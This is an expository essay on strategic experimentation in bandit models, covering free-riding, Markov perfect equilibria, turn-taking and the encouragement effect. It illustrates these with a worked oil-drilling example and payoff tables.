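# Information sharing between competing learners and the incentive to experiment

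## Bandits, beliefs and the value of a shared result

Strategic experimentation is the study, mostly by economists and more recently by computer scientists, of learners who try the same uncertain option and can learn from one another's trials as well as their own. A standard example is two health authorities in neighbouring countries. Both have an established drug that cures a known share of patients, and both could give some patients a new drug that may cure many more or may be little better than a placebo. Trying the new drug is risky because, if it is useless, the patients who get it miss the established drug, which would have helped some of them. But the new drug is the same in both countries, so doctors can learn as much from a cure in the other country as from one at home, without putting their own patients at risk. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady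 and Cripps, 2004) uses this example and another in which oil companies decide how much money to put into an unexplored site that could hold large reserves or none, and where one company's strike would bring in all the others.

One learner's result is worth something to another, and we can calculate its value with a simple model. But a learner who expects to see other people's results has less reason to run trials, and if everybody reasons this way, trials that would have benefited all of them may never happen. How much they lose, and whether they still end up better off than they would alone, depends on what exactly they share and on whether one learner's success hurts another. These effects are easier to follow once the single learner's problem is clear.

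### The bandit problem

The single learner's problem is called a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must choose on each pull between the machine that looks best so far and another that might be better. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, trace the economic work on one gambler to Michael Rothschild in 1974 and the work on several gamblers to Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris in 1999.

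Nearly everything here requires only two arms. The safe arm has a known payoff, and the risky arm has an unknown payoff that may be better or worse. A learner experiments, or explores, by using the risky arm while still unsure whether it is good.

An experiment gives up some payoff now for a possible gain later, so patience matters. The models discount later payoffs, so that one arriving after a time t counts for only e^(−rt) of its face value, where r is the discount rate. Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, mention another reading that some people find more natural, in which the game has a fixed chance of ending after each round. Under that reading, a learner with a high r expects the game to end soon and so has little use for knowledge about the machines.

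A learner's information state is its current beliefs about how good each arm is, given all results seen so far. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) define it formally as the set of posterior distributions (beliefs after updating on the evidence) for the average reward of each arm. With one safe arm and one risky arm that is either good or bad, the information state reduces to a single number, the probability p that the risky arm is good.

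### The exponential bandit

Renault and colleagues call the exponential bandit the workhorse of this literature. In the version of Keller and colleagues, which is set in continuous time, the safe arm yields s per unit of time. The risky arm yields nothing if it is bad. If it is good, it yields lump-sum payoffs at random moments, at an average rate of λ lumps per unit of time, for an average payoff of g per unit of time, where g is greater than s. The wait for the first lump from a good arm follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, which gives the model its name. The first lump is called a breakthrough, and it shows that the arm is good.

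This is a strong assumption, since few doctors would take one recovered patient as proof that a drug works. Keller and colleagues present the completely useless bad drug as a limiting case. The assumption makes the model solvable by hand, because the belief follows a fixed path until there is a breakthrough.

The path comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that K learners use the risky arm for a short time dt, all of them see all results, and nothing happens. If the arm is bad, silence was certain. If it is good, silence had probability 1 − Kλdt. The updated belief is therefore

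p(1 − Kλdt) / [1 − p + p(1 − Kλdt)],

which is lower than p by about Kλp(1 − p)dt. Over longer stretches it is easier to work with the odds, p/(1 − p). They shrink by the factor e^(−λT), where T is the total time spent on the risky arm, added up over all the learners. One learner's two fruitless years weigh exactly as much as one fruitless year each for two learners who pool their results.

The example used from here on has s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, where μ = r/λ is the discount rate relative to the speed at which a good arm reveals itself. A good oil site gives its first strike after ten years on average (λ = 0.1), and the company discounts at ten per cent a year (r = 0.1). If the company starts at p = 1/2 and drills without a strike, its belief that the site is good drops to 0.27 after ten years and 0.12 after twenty.

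### When to give up

A learner stops experimenting when its belief that the risky arm is good falls below a cut-off. A learner who cares only about the present switches to the safe arm when the risky arm's expected payoff, gp, falls below s, which happens when p falls below s/g. In the example, this myopic cut-off is 1/2.

A learner who cares about the future should hold on longer, since a breakthrough would improve every later payoff. How much longer follows from a comparison at the very last moment of experimenting. One more instant on the risky arm costs s − gp per unit of time in payoff forgone. It brings a breakthrough at rate λp, and the breakthrough lifts the learner from s to g for ever after, which is worth (g − s)/r today. If nothing happens, the learner stops, exactly as she would have done anyway. She should therefore quit when s − gp equals λp(g − s)/r, and solving for p gives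 the lone cut-off

μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs].

In the example, the cost is 1 − 2p and the benefit is p, so the lone learner quits at 1/3. This policy is the lone optimum, which Keller and colleagues call the single-agent optimum. In an earlier draft under the same title, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) describe the lone learner as cutting her losses for good, because she sees no new evidence once she is back on the safe arm. If the arm is good and her initial belief is 1/2, she discovers that it is good with probability 1/2 and otherwise abandons it.

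The exponential bandit is a special case. For an arm with any prior, the corresponding quantity is the Gittins index, the safe payoff that would make a lone learner indifferent between the two arms. At a belief of 1/2, the example's risky arm has an expected payoff of 1 but an index of 4/3. The difference of 1/3 is the value of what the learner might find out by trying it.

Now let N learners pool all their results and choose whatever maximises their joint payoff. This is the team optimum. The cost of an instant on one risky arm is still s − gp, but a breakthrough now lifts N payoffs from s to g. The benefit is N times as large and the cost is the same, so the team should persist to a lower belief:

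μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

With the example's numbers, the team's cut-off is 1/(N + 2). At a belief of 1/4, drilling costs the driller 0.5 per unit of time and is worth 0.25 to her, so a company on its own would already have stopped. The drilling is worth another 0.25 to a second company that sees the result and pays nothing. The two benefits together just cover the cost, so a team of two should stop at 1/4. Because both the cost and the benefit grow in proportion to the number of risky arms in use, the team should put every member on the risky arm above its cut-off and nobody below it.

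Cripps and colleagues' equations imply that a team of N behaves like a single learner who receives evidence N times as fast, which has the same effect on the cut-off as making her N times as patient. Renault and colleagues get a parallel result in discrete time, where two learners take turns. The planner's problem is then that of one learner with discount factor √δ instead of δ, and she is more patient because √δ is closer to 1.

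The table gives the team optimum for the oil site, starting from a belief of 1/2. The third and fourth columns show the number of years until the team gives up if no strike comes. Payoffs are averages per unit of time, so using the safe arm forever is worth 1 and a known good arm is worth 2.

| Learners pooling results | Cut-off belief | Total years of drilling | Calendar years | Chance of finding a good arm | Payoff to each |
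|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 2/3 | 1.192 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 4/5 | 1.267 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 24.0 | 2.4 | 10/11 | 1.358 |

If the risky arm is good, the team discovers this with probability N/(N + 1). Larger teams experiment more in total but finish sooner. Keller and colleagues distinguish the amount of experimentation, which is the total use of the risky arm before everyone gives up, from its intensity, which is the number of learners using the arm at a given moment. The amount depends only on the starting belief and the belief at which everyone stops.

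Sharing therefore helps a team through both speed and persistence, and the payoff formula separates the two effects. If two companies pool their results but still stop at the lone cut-off of 1/3, each gets 1.177, compared with 1.125 alone and 1.192 at the team optimum, so most of the gain comes from speed. Ten companies that stop at 1/3 each get 1.233 out of a possible 1.358, which loses more than half of the possible gain over working alone. However many companies share, a group that stops at 1/3 can never get more than 1.25, because it misses half of the good sites, whereas full knowledge from the start would give 1.5. The larger the group, the more it matters that its members keep experimenting when self-interest would lead each of them to stop.

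### What learners see of one another

So far the learners have either been alone or have seen everything. The literature distinguishes several arrangements, and many of the conclusions depend on which one applies.

Under private learning, each learner sees only her own results. Each has a separate information state and faces the same problem as a lone learner. Jagadeesan and colleagues, who study online platforms that learn from their users, describe this case as platforms with separate data repositories.

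When learners share everything, each sees the others' actions and the results. Brânzei and Peres call this perfect monitoring, and Renault and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes it. If the learners also started from the same belief, their beliefs stay identical as results arrive, so they have a shared information state.

In an intermediate case, learners see one another's actions but not the results. The survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) gives everyday examples: consumers see what other people buy but not how much they enjoy it, and a firm may see which suppliers a competitor uses without knowing whether the competitor is satisfied. Actions still carry information. If a company follows the lone optimum and is still drilling in the eighth year, it must have struck oil, because otherwise it would have left after 6.9 years.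 But a learner who knows that others are watching may consider what they will conclude when deciding how to act, which makes this case much harder to analyse. Hörner and Skrzypacz also point out that the reverse occurs, as when co-authors see each other's output but not the hours that went into it.

In the oil site example, the companies' beliefs depend on whether they share results. Two companies have each drilled for five years and found nothing. Under private learning, each holds a belief of 0.38, above the lone cut-off of 1/3, and will drill for almost two more years. If they share their results, both know of ten fruitless years, and their common belief is 0.27. Companies acting as a team would each continue for another half a year or so, because the team's cut-off is 0.25. But a company that weighed only its own gain would stop, because 0.27 is below 1/3. Sharing bad news can therefore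 end an experiment that would have continued under private learning.

### Equilibrium

The team optimum is what the learners should do to maximize their joint benefit. To predict what they will do when each acts for herself, economists look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, start from the stricter concept of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which this holds after every possible course of events, including unexpected ones. This rules out empty threats, which a learner would not carry out when the time came because doing so would leave her worse off.

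A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a further restriction: everybody uses Markov strategies, which depend only on those parts of the past that affect payoffs from now on. In the exponential bandit with shared results, the only such part is the current belief p, so every learner's action depends only on p. Suppose that p has fallen to 0.3. The companies act the same way whether both of them drilled or one did all the drilling while the other watched, so the company that drilled cannot punish the other for holding back.

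Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly because dynamic games often have many equilibria and this concept removes most of them. They also argue that it describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and follows the principle that bygones are bygones. The concept needs some adaptation when results stay private, because learners then have no common belief on which to base their strategies. For that case, Brânzei and Peres use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each learner to play optimally given her beliefs at every point and to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

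The answers depend on the equilibrium concept. Keller and colleagues prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium of the game with shared results falls short of the team optimum because learners free-ride, leaving others to run experiments whose results they will see anyway. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, find that much of this shortfall comes from the Markov restriction, and that learners who may respond to one another's past actions can sometimes reach the team optimum.

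## Free-riding when every result is shared

Suppose the two oil companies agree to follow the team optimum and drill together until the belief that the site is good has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4. Each can then expect a payoff of 1.192. But a company that trusts its partner to keep the agreement has a better plan: drill for about 1.7 years, until the belief has fallen to 0.42, then go back to the old site and watch. That raises its expected payoff to 1.239. The partner, who now does the rest of the drilling alone, can expect only 1.131. (These figures, like the others for the two companies, come from putting the example's numbers into the payoff formulas of Keller and colleagues.)

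The partner then expects little more than the 1.125 that a company expects with nobody to share with, and it has the same reason to break the agreement. The outcome depends on when a self-interested learner prefers watching to experimenting.

### When to leave the work to others

Write u for a learner's expected payoff at belief p, and u′ for the slope of that payoff as p changes. A trial of the risky arm, whether her own or somebody else's, benefits her at the rate

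b = λp[g − u − (1 − p)u′]/r.

The term λp(g − u)/r is the chance of a breakthrough multiplied by what a breakthrough would add to her payoff from then on. The rest of b subtracts what she loses when the trial produces nothing and everybody becomes a little more pessimistic. Only the learner who runs the trial bears its cost, s − gp. So if K other learners are using the risky arm, she gets Kb whatever she does, and she adds a trial of her own only if b is at least s − gp.

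Keller and colleagues turn this into a test that is easier to apply. A learner who only watches has a payoff of s + Kb. When the benefit b equals the cost s − gp, that payoff is s + K(s − gp). A learner experiments if their payoff is above this value and leaves the experimenting to the others if it is below.

With one other company drilling, the line in the example is 2 − 2p. At a belief of 0.40, a company joins its partner only if it expects more than 1.20. Even the team optimum is worth only 1.08 to each company at that belief, so no arrangement can give both companies more than 1.20, and at least one will want to stop. This is the argument behind Keller and colleagues' result that no Markov perfect equilibrium reaches the team optimum. The temptation to stop also grows with the size of the group. With three others drilling, the line at a belief of 0.40 is 1.60.

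If nobody else is drilling, K is zero and the line is the safe payoff. The company then keeps drilling until its belief falls to the lone cut-off of 1/3. So there is a range of beliefs above 1/3 in which each company would rather watch if its partner drills and drill if its partner watches.

Sharing cannot leave either company worse off in this game, because each could ignore the other's results and follow the lone optimum. Each company therefore gets at least 1.125 in any Markov perfect equilibrium. The average payoff cannot exceed 1.192, the payoff from the team optimum. The remaining question is how much of that gap self-interested companies close.

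### Both companies drill part-time

Keller and colleagues first look for an equilibrium in which all learners behave alike, and they find exactly one. It relies on the fact that a learner can split her budget between the two arms. At optimistic beliefs everybody uses the risky arm full-time. At beliefs below the lone cut-off nobody uses it. In between, each learner puts just enough of her budget into the risky arm to leave the others indifferent between drilling and watching. That fraction is

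k = (u − s) / [(N − 1)(s − gp)],

which follows from the line above, since the N − 1 other learners together contribute K = (N − 1)k.

In the two-company example, u equals 3p − (1 − p)ln[2p/(1 − p)] in the part-time range. The companies enter that range after less than a year, when their belief falls to 0.456. Each still spends 79 per cent of its budget on the new site at a belief of 0.45, but only 14 per cent at 0.40 and less than one per cent at 0.35.

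Two companies drilling at full speed would bring the belief down to 0.40 in two years, but in this equilibrium they take about four and a half. They reach 0.35 after about 45 years. They never reach the cut-off of 1/3, because the fraction of the budget they spend on drilling shrinks with the square of the remaining distance to it. Keller and colleagues prove this in their 2003 draft and compare it to a joint research paper on which each co-author does less and less work without ever withdrawing.

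However many companies there are, everyone's belief approaches 1/3, so total drilling approaches 6.9 years, the same amount one company would do alone. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris found that learners in their model experiment for longer than a lone learner would, in the hope of encouraging others to experiment later. That motive is missing here because a breakthrough settles the question, so a company that succeeds has nothing more to learn from the others.

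Adding companies can even slow learning. To keep one company indifferent between drilling and not drilling at a given belief, the others must together do a fixed amount of drilling, however many there are. At a belief of 0.40, two companies together do the work of 0.27 full-time drillers, and ten companies do the work of only 0.15.

The table shows how this affects payoffs when the starting belief is 1/2. The fourth column is a hypothetical case in which all the companies drill full-time until the belief falls to 1/3 and then stop.

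| Companies sharing results | Part-time below a belief of | Payoff in the symmetric equilibrium | Payoff if all drilled full-time to 1/3 | Payoff at the team optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.456 | 1.147 | 1.177 | 1.192 |
| 4 | 0.480 | 1.152 | 1.210 | 1.267 |
| 10 | 0.492 | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.358 |

A second company raises the payoff from 1.125 to 1.147, and the next eight together add only 0.006. The payoff cannot exceed 1.154, however many companies there are.

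Two companies get about a third of the possible benefit from sharing, 0.022 out of 0.067. They lose about 0.030 of the remaining 0.045 by drilling too slowly and 0.015 by stopping too early. Ten companies lose more by stopping too early than by drilling too slowly.

The gain of 0.022 arises because sharing halves the cost of drilling while leaving each company the same 1/2 chance of finding out that a good site is good. Under private learning, each company drills for up to 6.9 years, for a total of up to 13.9, while under sharing they drill for 6.9 years between them. The delay under sharing offsets part of the saving.

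Sharing may be worse for anyone outside the two companies. If the site is good, companies that keep their results private miss the oil only if both fail, which happens with probability 1/4, while companies that share miss it with probability 1/2. Sharing therefore makes the companies better off but makes it less likely that anyone discovers the oil. The model gives outsiders no stake in the discovery, so its payoffs don't include this loss.

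### Taking turns

Part-time drilling is a clumsy solution when each company wants to do the opposite of the other. They could instead agree on who drills. But when the companies are identical, it is never an equilibrium for each to have its own cut-off, with one stopping early to watch while the other continues down to 1/3.

To see why, call the company that watches at the end A and the one that drills at the end B. Just above 1/3, A learns from B's drilling without paying for it, so A has the higher payoff. As beliefs become more optimistic, A's payoff therefore crosses the line 2 − 2p first, at a belief of 0.436. Above that point A wants to drill whatever B does, but B's payoff is at first still below the line, so B would rather watch while A drills. B therefore watches at some beliefs and drills at lower ones, which is not a cut-off strategy.

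Giving both companies the same cut-off does not work either. Just before stopping, both would be drilling with payoffs barely above the safe one, and each would prefer to let the other do the last of the drilling.

The 2003 draft by Keller and colleagues gives an intuition based on timing. The total amount of drilling is fixed, so the companies can only affect how soon each stage arrives. B will have to do the last stretch alone, so it is in no hurry to get there. A is looking forward to that stretch and will pay to reach it sooner.

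The simplest equilibrium therefore has one swap. In the example, both companies drill for the first ten months. Then A drills alone for another ten months while B watches. At a belief of 0.436 they switch roles, and B drills alone for 4.4 years, until the belief reaches 1/3 and both give up. A's expected payoff is 1.190 and B's is 1.143.

| Arrangement for two companies | Total years of drilling without a strike | Years until they stop | Payoffs |
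|---|---|---|---|
| Private learning | 13.9 | 6.9 | 1.125 each |
| Shared results, both part-time | 6.9 | never | 1.147 each |
| Shared results, one swap | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.190 and 1.143 |
| Team optimum | 11.0 | 5.5 | 1.192 each |

The companies do the same total amount of drilling as in the symmetric equilibrium, but much faster. At a belief of 0.40, one company is always drilling full-time, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium the companies drill part-time and together do about a quarter as much. The average payoff is 1.167 instead of 1.147, although B does slightly worse.

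Keller and colleagues show that this one-swap equilibrium is the least efficient of those in which the companies always use one arm at a time and swap finitely often. If they swap more often, their payoffs move closer together. Both then stay willing to drill at the same time down to a lower belief, so they learn faster. With very frequent swaps, each company in the example could get close to 1.168, more than either gets from drilling part-time. The average payoff is only about 0.002 higher than with a single swap, so the main benefit here is fairness.

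In any equilibrium with finitely many swaps, experimentation must stop at 1/3, however well the companies divide the work. One company has to experiment last, and it knows that no other company will continue after it stops. It therefore faces the same decision as a lone learner and stops at the same point.

Keller and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing equilibria in which neither company has a final turn. The turns get shorter and shorter, with infinitely many of them in a finite time. If one company skips its turn, the belief doesn't fall far enough for the other to begin its own, so the company that skipped loses the free information it would have received. The companies can get as close as they like to the team's cut-off of 1/4, and so do almost the efficient amount of drilling. But only one of them drills at a time in the final phase, so the drilling still takes too long.

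It's hard to see how real companies could behave like this, since nobody can swap roles infinitely often in a few months. The construction fails if turns have a minimum length, so it matters what happens when time comes in discrete steps.

### Never more than one extra trial

*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012) mainly studies results that stay private, but it starts with a benchmark in which two players see each other's results. The players choose an arm once per period and, as before, a single success proves that the risky arm is good. If a lone learner would give up after K failed trials, then in every Nash equilibrium the two players together make K − 1, K or K + 1 trials before they stop.

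This result is stronger than the earlier ones because it doesn't assume Markov strategies. Players may randomise, and they may reward or punish each other for past behaviour in any way.

Below the team's cut-off, further trials lower the players' joint payoff, so at least one player would do better to use the safe arm forever. The trials must therefore end at some point. In the last period with a trial, the player running it knows that no more trials will follow if it fails, so she runs it only if a lone learner would. Two players may run trials at the same time in that period, which accounts for the possible extra trial.

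The players also cannot stop too early, because a player who expects no more help from the other faces the lone learner's problem and would keep experimenting. The lower figure of K − 1 arises only when the starting belief leaves a lone learner exactly indifferent about her last trial.

Randomising doesn't lead players to experiment below the lone cut-off either. A player would experiment there only if they expected to benefit later even if this trial failed. That requires someone to experiment at a still lower belief, and the same reasoning applies to that person. Repeating the argument eventually requires someone to experiment below the team's cut-off, where nobody does.

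If the oil companies decide once a year, a lone company should make seven yearly trials at the site before giving up. Two companies that see each other's results will make seven or eight between them, but if they acted as a team they should make eleven.

So punishments cannot increase experimentation when one success settles the question and everyone sees it. Hörner, Klein and Rady find that learners who respond to past actions can sometimes reach the team optimum, but that result must depend on news that arrives in some other way. The bound also applies only to the amount of experimentation. Players can still differ in how quickly they get through their trials, and Heidhues and colleagues note that near the end they may get stuck waiting to see who will run the last one.

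### When the learners are not alike

Companies stop drilling and later start again because they are identical. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) instead give one player a better technology, so that a good risky arm pays off more often for her than for the other player. This makes the stronger player's trials both more informative and more profitable.

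If the difference between the players is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both use simple cut-offs. The stronger player uses the cut-off that would be optimal if it were alone, and the weaker one stops experimenting earlier and watches. This equilibrium holds because a weak partner produces little information, so the strong player gains little by waiting for it and is not tempted to pause as B was in the earlier example.

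Whenever this equilibrium exists, it gives the highest total payoff of all the Markov perfect equilibria. This partly reverses the result for equal players, among whom more frequent swaps speed up learning. When players are unequal, a swap also replaces a fast learner with a slow one for a while, so swapping more often can speed up learning or slow it down. In every Markov perfect equilibrium, the players still produce the same total amount of information before they give up.

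Das and colleagues suggest a testable prediction. In developing countries, the technological gap between a multinational oil company and a small local firm is probably larger, so the local firm should more often wait until the multinational has struck oil. They present no data to test this.

The players may also differ in what they give up by experimenting. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, again find that an equilibrium in cut-off strategies exists if and only if the difference between the players' safe options is large enough, and that the player with the better safe option experiments less. They see this as a reason why new technologies often come from start-ups rather than market leaders, which would have to divert effort from a profitable business.

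The oil example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one company's old site yields 1.2 while its partner's yields 1. We can apply the same line test using each company's own safe payoff. Alone, the richer company would drill at the new site for 2.9 years before giving up, but with the partner it does not drill at all. The poorer company drills by itself for the full 6.9 years, and its expected payoff is 1.125, the same as with no partner. The richer company's expected payoff rises from 1.225 alone to 1.35 with the partner.

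Here, sharing benefits only the company that was already better off. Simple cut-offs can arise with much less inequality than this. In the example, they become possible once the richer company's old site yields about 1.06, a gap of six per cent.

A plausible objection to the start-up story is that a market leader often gains more from a new technology than a start-up does, for instance because it has more customers. The model keeps the value of a good risky arm separate from the value of the safe one. If the two rise together, the leader gives up more by experimenting but also gains more if the technology is good, and the prediction is no longer clear.

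### Copying a learner who does not react

In all these games, the learner who experiments knows that others are watching and adjusts. Computer scientists have also studied watched learners that run a standard algorithm without adjusting. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, ask how much a free rider gains by watching such a learner.

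Their setting has several arms, all with unknown average rewards, and no safe arm. They measure performance by regret, the difference between what a learner would have earned by always using the best arm and what she actually earned. A learner on her own can't avoid regret that grows with time, because she must occasionally return to arms that look worse in case she had bad luck with them. The best algorithms keep this regret proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each arm an optimistic score, equal to its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the learner gathers more data on that arm. It then picks the arm with the highest score.

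Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider who watches one such learner can keep her total regret below a fixed constant, no matter how long the game lasts. If she sees the other learner's rewards, she can do this by dividing time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, she checks whether the other learner has tried every arm often enough. If so, she plays the arm with the best average in the other learner's data until the period ends. If not, she runs the missing trials herself.

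A free-rider may not even need to see the rewards. If the other learner runs UCB, the free-rider can achieve constant regret by always choosing the arm that learner has used most often. This works because UCB is very unlikely to spend a large share of its time on poor arms. Good average performance alone would not be enough. Jung and colleagues describe a learner who usually runs UCB but, with a small probability, spends a long stretch on the arm that has looked worst so far. That learner's regret still grows only logarithmically, but someone who copies the learner's most frequent choice no longer has constant regret.

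These results measure the temptation to free-ride, but not what happens when everyone gives in to it. The free rider doesn't do her share of the exploring, but the watched learner loses nothing, because she explores exactly as much as she would alone. If the watched learner could also watch, she would face the same choice as the oil companies.

Free-riding is harder when the free rider's tastes differ from those of the people she copies. Jung and colleagues use the example of diners who give different weight to a restaurant's noise, decor or novelty. A free rider who knows the other diners' tastes, choices and experiences can still reach constant regret, provided that her tastes are a weighted combination of theirs and that they try every restaurant often enough. If she doesn't know their tastes, she may be unable to tell a restaurant she would love from one she would hate, because a diner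 with the opposite preferences could have had the same experiences at either. If she knows their tastes and choices but not how much they enjoyed their meals, her regret can also grow logarithmically, as it would if she explored on her own.

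## When shared results lead others to experiment more

The two oil companies together drill no further than one of them would alone, unless they swap roles infinitely often. This result assumes that a single strike settles whether the site is worth drilling. If a strike is weaker evidence, a company has a reason to keep drilling past the point where it would stop if it were alone, because a strike would bring its partner back to the site and it would then learn more from the partner's drilling.

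Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, described this motive and called it the encouragement effect. In their model the risky arm pays out continuously, with random noise on top, rather as a shop's takings vary from day to day. Good and bad news arrive all the time in tiny amounts, so the belief p wanders up and down and never reaches certainty. If d is the difference between the average payoffs of a good and a bad arm, and σ is the size of the noise, one learner's trial benefits everyone who sees it at the rate

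b = ½ [p(1 − p)d/σ]² u″/r,

where u″ measures how strongly the payoff u curves upwards as p rises. The curve bends upwards because learners can return to the safe arm after bad news, so they gain more from a rise in p than they lose from an equal fall.

Learners free-ride in this model too, but the prospect of other people's trials also encourages them to experiment. Just above the belief at which everybody gives up, a little good news makes the whole group more optimistic, and they all experiment more. A learner who experiments now brings about that increase sooner.

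### Why a conclusive breakthrough removes the effect

Keller and colleagues give two conditions for encouragement. A learner's trial must make the others more likely to experiment later, and their later trials must still be valuable to that learner.

In the exponential bandit, only a breakthrough can lead the others to experiment again once they have become pessimistic. But a breakthrough also leaves a learner with nothing more to learn, so she gains nothing from their new experiments. A learner about to give up therefore makes the same calculation as she would alone.

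### When a success is good news but not proof

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) changes one assumption of the exponential bandit by letting a bad arm also pay lump sums, at a lower rate (λ₀) than a good one (λ₁). A success therefore multiplies the odds that the arm is good by λ₁/λ₀, and T years of drilling without a success multiply them by e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)T).

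Their numerical example can be restated in terms of oil. A good site gives a strike every 6.7 years on average and a bad one every 20 years. Per unit of time, a good site is worth 3, a bad site 1 and the company's old site 1.5, and the company discounts at ten per cent a year. One strike triples the odds that a new site is good, and eleven years without a strike bring the odds back to where they were. Drilling a new site is immediately worth more than staying at the old one when the company puts the probability that the new site is good above 0.25.

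A lone company stops drilling at a belief of 0.162. At that point, it forgoes a payoff of 0.175 per unit of time by drilling. A strike would raise its belief to 0.368 and its expected payoff from 1.5 to 1.764, a gain of 0.264. The benefit of drilling is this gain multiplied by the rate of strikes relative to the discount rate, which is 0.66. This gives 0.175, equal to the payoff forgone.

If the company has a partner who sees all the results, a strike would still lift the belief to 0.368. That is above 0.25, so the partner would certainly drill too, and the company would learn faster whether the strike was luck. In the equilibrium where both companies behave alike, this raises the company's expected payoff after a strike to 1.784 and the benefit of drilling to 0.188. The cost stays at 0.175, so the company keeps drilling.

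The same reasoning applies to every Markov perfect equilibrium of the example. If nobody drilled below 0.162, a company at that belief could gain by drilling slightly longer, so stopping there would not be an equilibrium. Keller and Rady prove more generally that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of their model, at least one player experiments at beliefs where a lone learner would have stopped. Bolton and Harris had shown this only for the equilibrium in which all players behave alike.

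The effect is small, however. The table uses Keller and Rady's formulas with the numbers of the example.

| Arrangement | Cut-off belief | Total years of drilling without a strike, from a belief of 1/2 | Payoff to each at a belief of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 0.162 | 16.4 | 1.574 |
| Two companies, both part-time near the end | 0.159 | 16.6 | 1.589 |
| Two companies at the team optimum | 0.128 | 19.2 | 1.610 |

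Encouragement adds about three months of drilling, while the team optimum would add almost three years. The difference is large because the company counts only its own benefit from a trial, which the partner's presence raises by about seven per cent in the calculation at 0.162. A team would also count the partner's benefit, which roughly doubles the total.

The companies also drill too slowly. In the symmetric equilibrium, they start dividing their budgets between the two sites at a belief of about 0.22, and they cut back so sharply near 0.159 that the belief never quite reaches that level.

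Taking turns works better here than with conclusive breakthroughs, where any finite number of swaps left the last driller worse off near the end than part-time drilling would have. In the Poisson model, a limited number of swaps can make both companies better off than in the symmetric equilibrium. The last driller now stops at a lower belief than the companies in that equilibrium (about 0.158 in the example), because drilling faster raises everybody's payoff after a strike, which makes a strike more valuable.

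Promising the last driller a better deal after a strike might push this further, for instance if its partner agrees to do more of the later work. In several such equilibria that Keller and Rady compute, the last driller does persist longer, and average payoffs rise at pessimistic beliefs. But the unequal deal also makes the other company stop drilling earlier, when both are still fairly optimistic, so average payoffs fall at those beliefs. Keller and Rady conjecture that no single equilibrium is best at every belief.

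In the most unequal of these equilibria, a company drilling alone can become better off as the news gets worse. If it finds nothing for a little longer, its partner will take over the drilling, and it can learn from the results without paying to drill.

### Learners who do not discount the future

Encouragement also requires some impatience, because a learner who experiments to get others to experiment sooner must care when their results arrive. The argument is clearest when learners do not discount at all, a case that Bolton and Harris (2000) worked out for noisy continuous payoffs in *Strategic experimentation*. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) extends the analysis to a much larger class of payoffs, including mixtures of steady noise and sudden jumps, and to risky arms with more than two possible qualities.

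Without discounting, payoffs that continue forever add up to infinity, so these models measure a learner's total shortfall from what she would earn if she knew the truth. Here f is the expected payoff under full information, s is the safe arm's payoff, and m is the risky arm's current expected payoff. A learner who uses only the safe arm falls short by f − s per unit of time. Spending a fraction k of her budget on the risky arm adds k(s − m) to that shortfall.

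Suppose that the others supply information at rate x, where one full-time experimenter supplies one unit. Since delay costs nothing in itself, the learner wants the smallest shortfall per unit of information:

[(f − s) + k(s − m)] / (x + k).

This ratio falls as k rises if x is below

I = (f − s)/(s − m),

and it rises with k if x is above I. Bolton and Harris call I the incentive to experiment. It is the gain from full information over the safe payoff, divided by the current cost of a trial. A learner experiments full-time if the others supply less than I and not at all if they supply more.

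In the first oil example, with s = 1, g = 2 and a belief of 1/4, full information is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, which is 0.25 more than the safe payoff. A trial costs 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the incentive I is 0.25/0.5 = 1/2. If the other company drills full-time, the shortfall from the full-information payoff, per unit of information, is 0.25 for watching and 0.375 for drilling, so the company watches. If the other company drills a quarter of the time, the shortfall is 1 for watching and 0.6 for drilling, so the company drills.

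In a symmetric equilibrium with part-time drilling, everyone must be indifferent, which requires the others together to supply exactly I. Each of N learners therefore experiments at intensity

I/(N − 1),

or full-time if this exceeds 1. At a belief of 1/4 the other companies together always supply half a unit. With two companies, each drills half-time and the total is one full-time driller. With ten companies, each drills one-eighteenth of the time, and the total is only 0.56. A team would put all ten on the site full-time.

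This rule does not depend on the learner's future payoff, so what others might do later cannot affect what she does now. Encouragement therefore disappears and only free-riding is left. Two risky arms with the same s, m and f give the same intensity, even if one produces rare, conclusive successes and the other produces frequent, weak evidence. This simplicity makes the undiscounted game useful as a building block in models of competing platforms.

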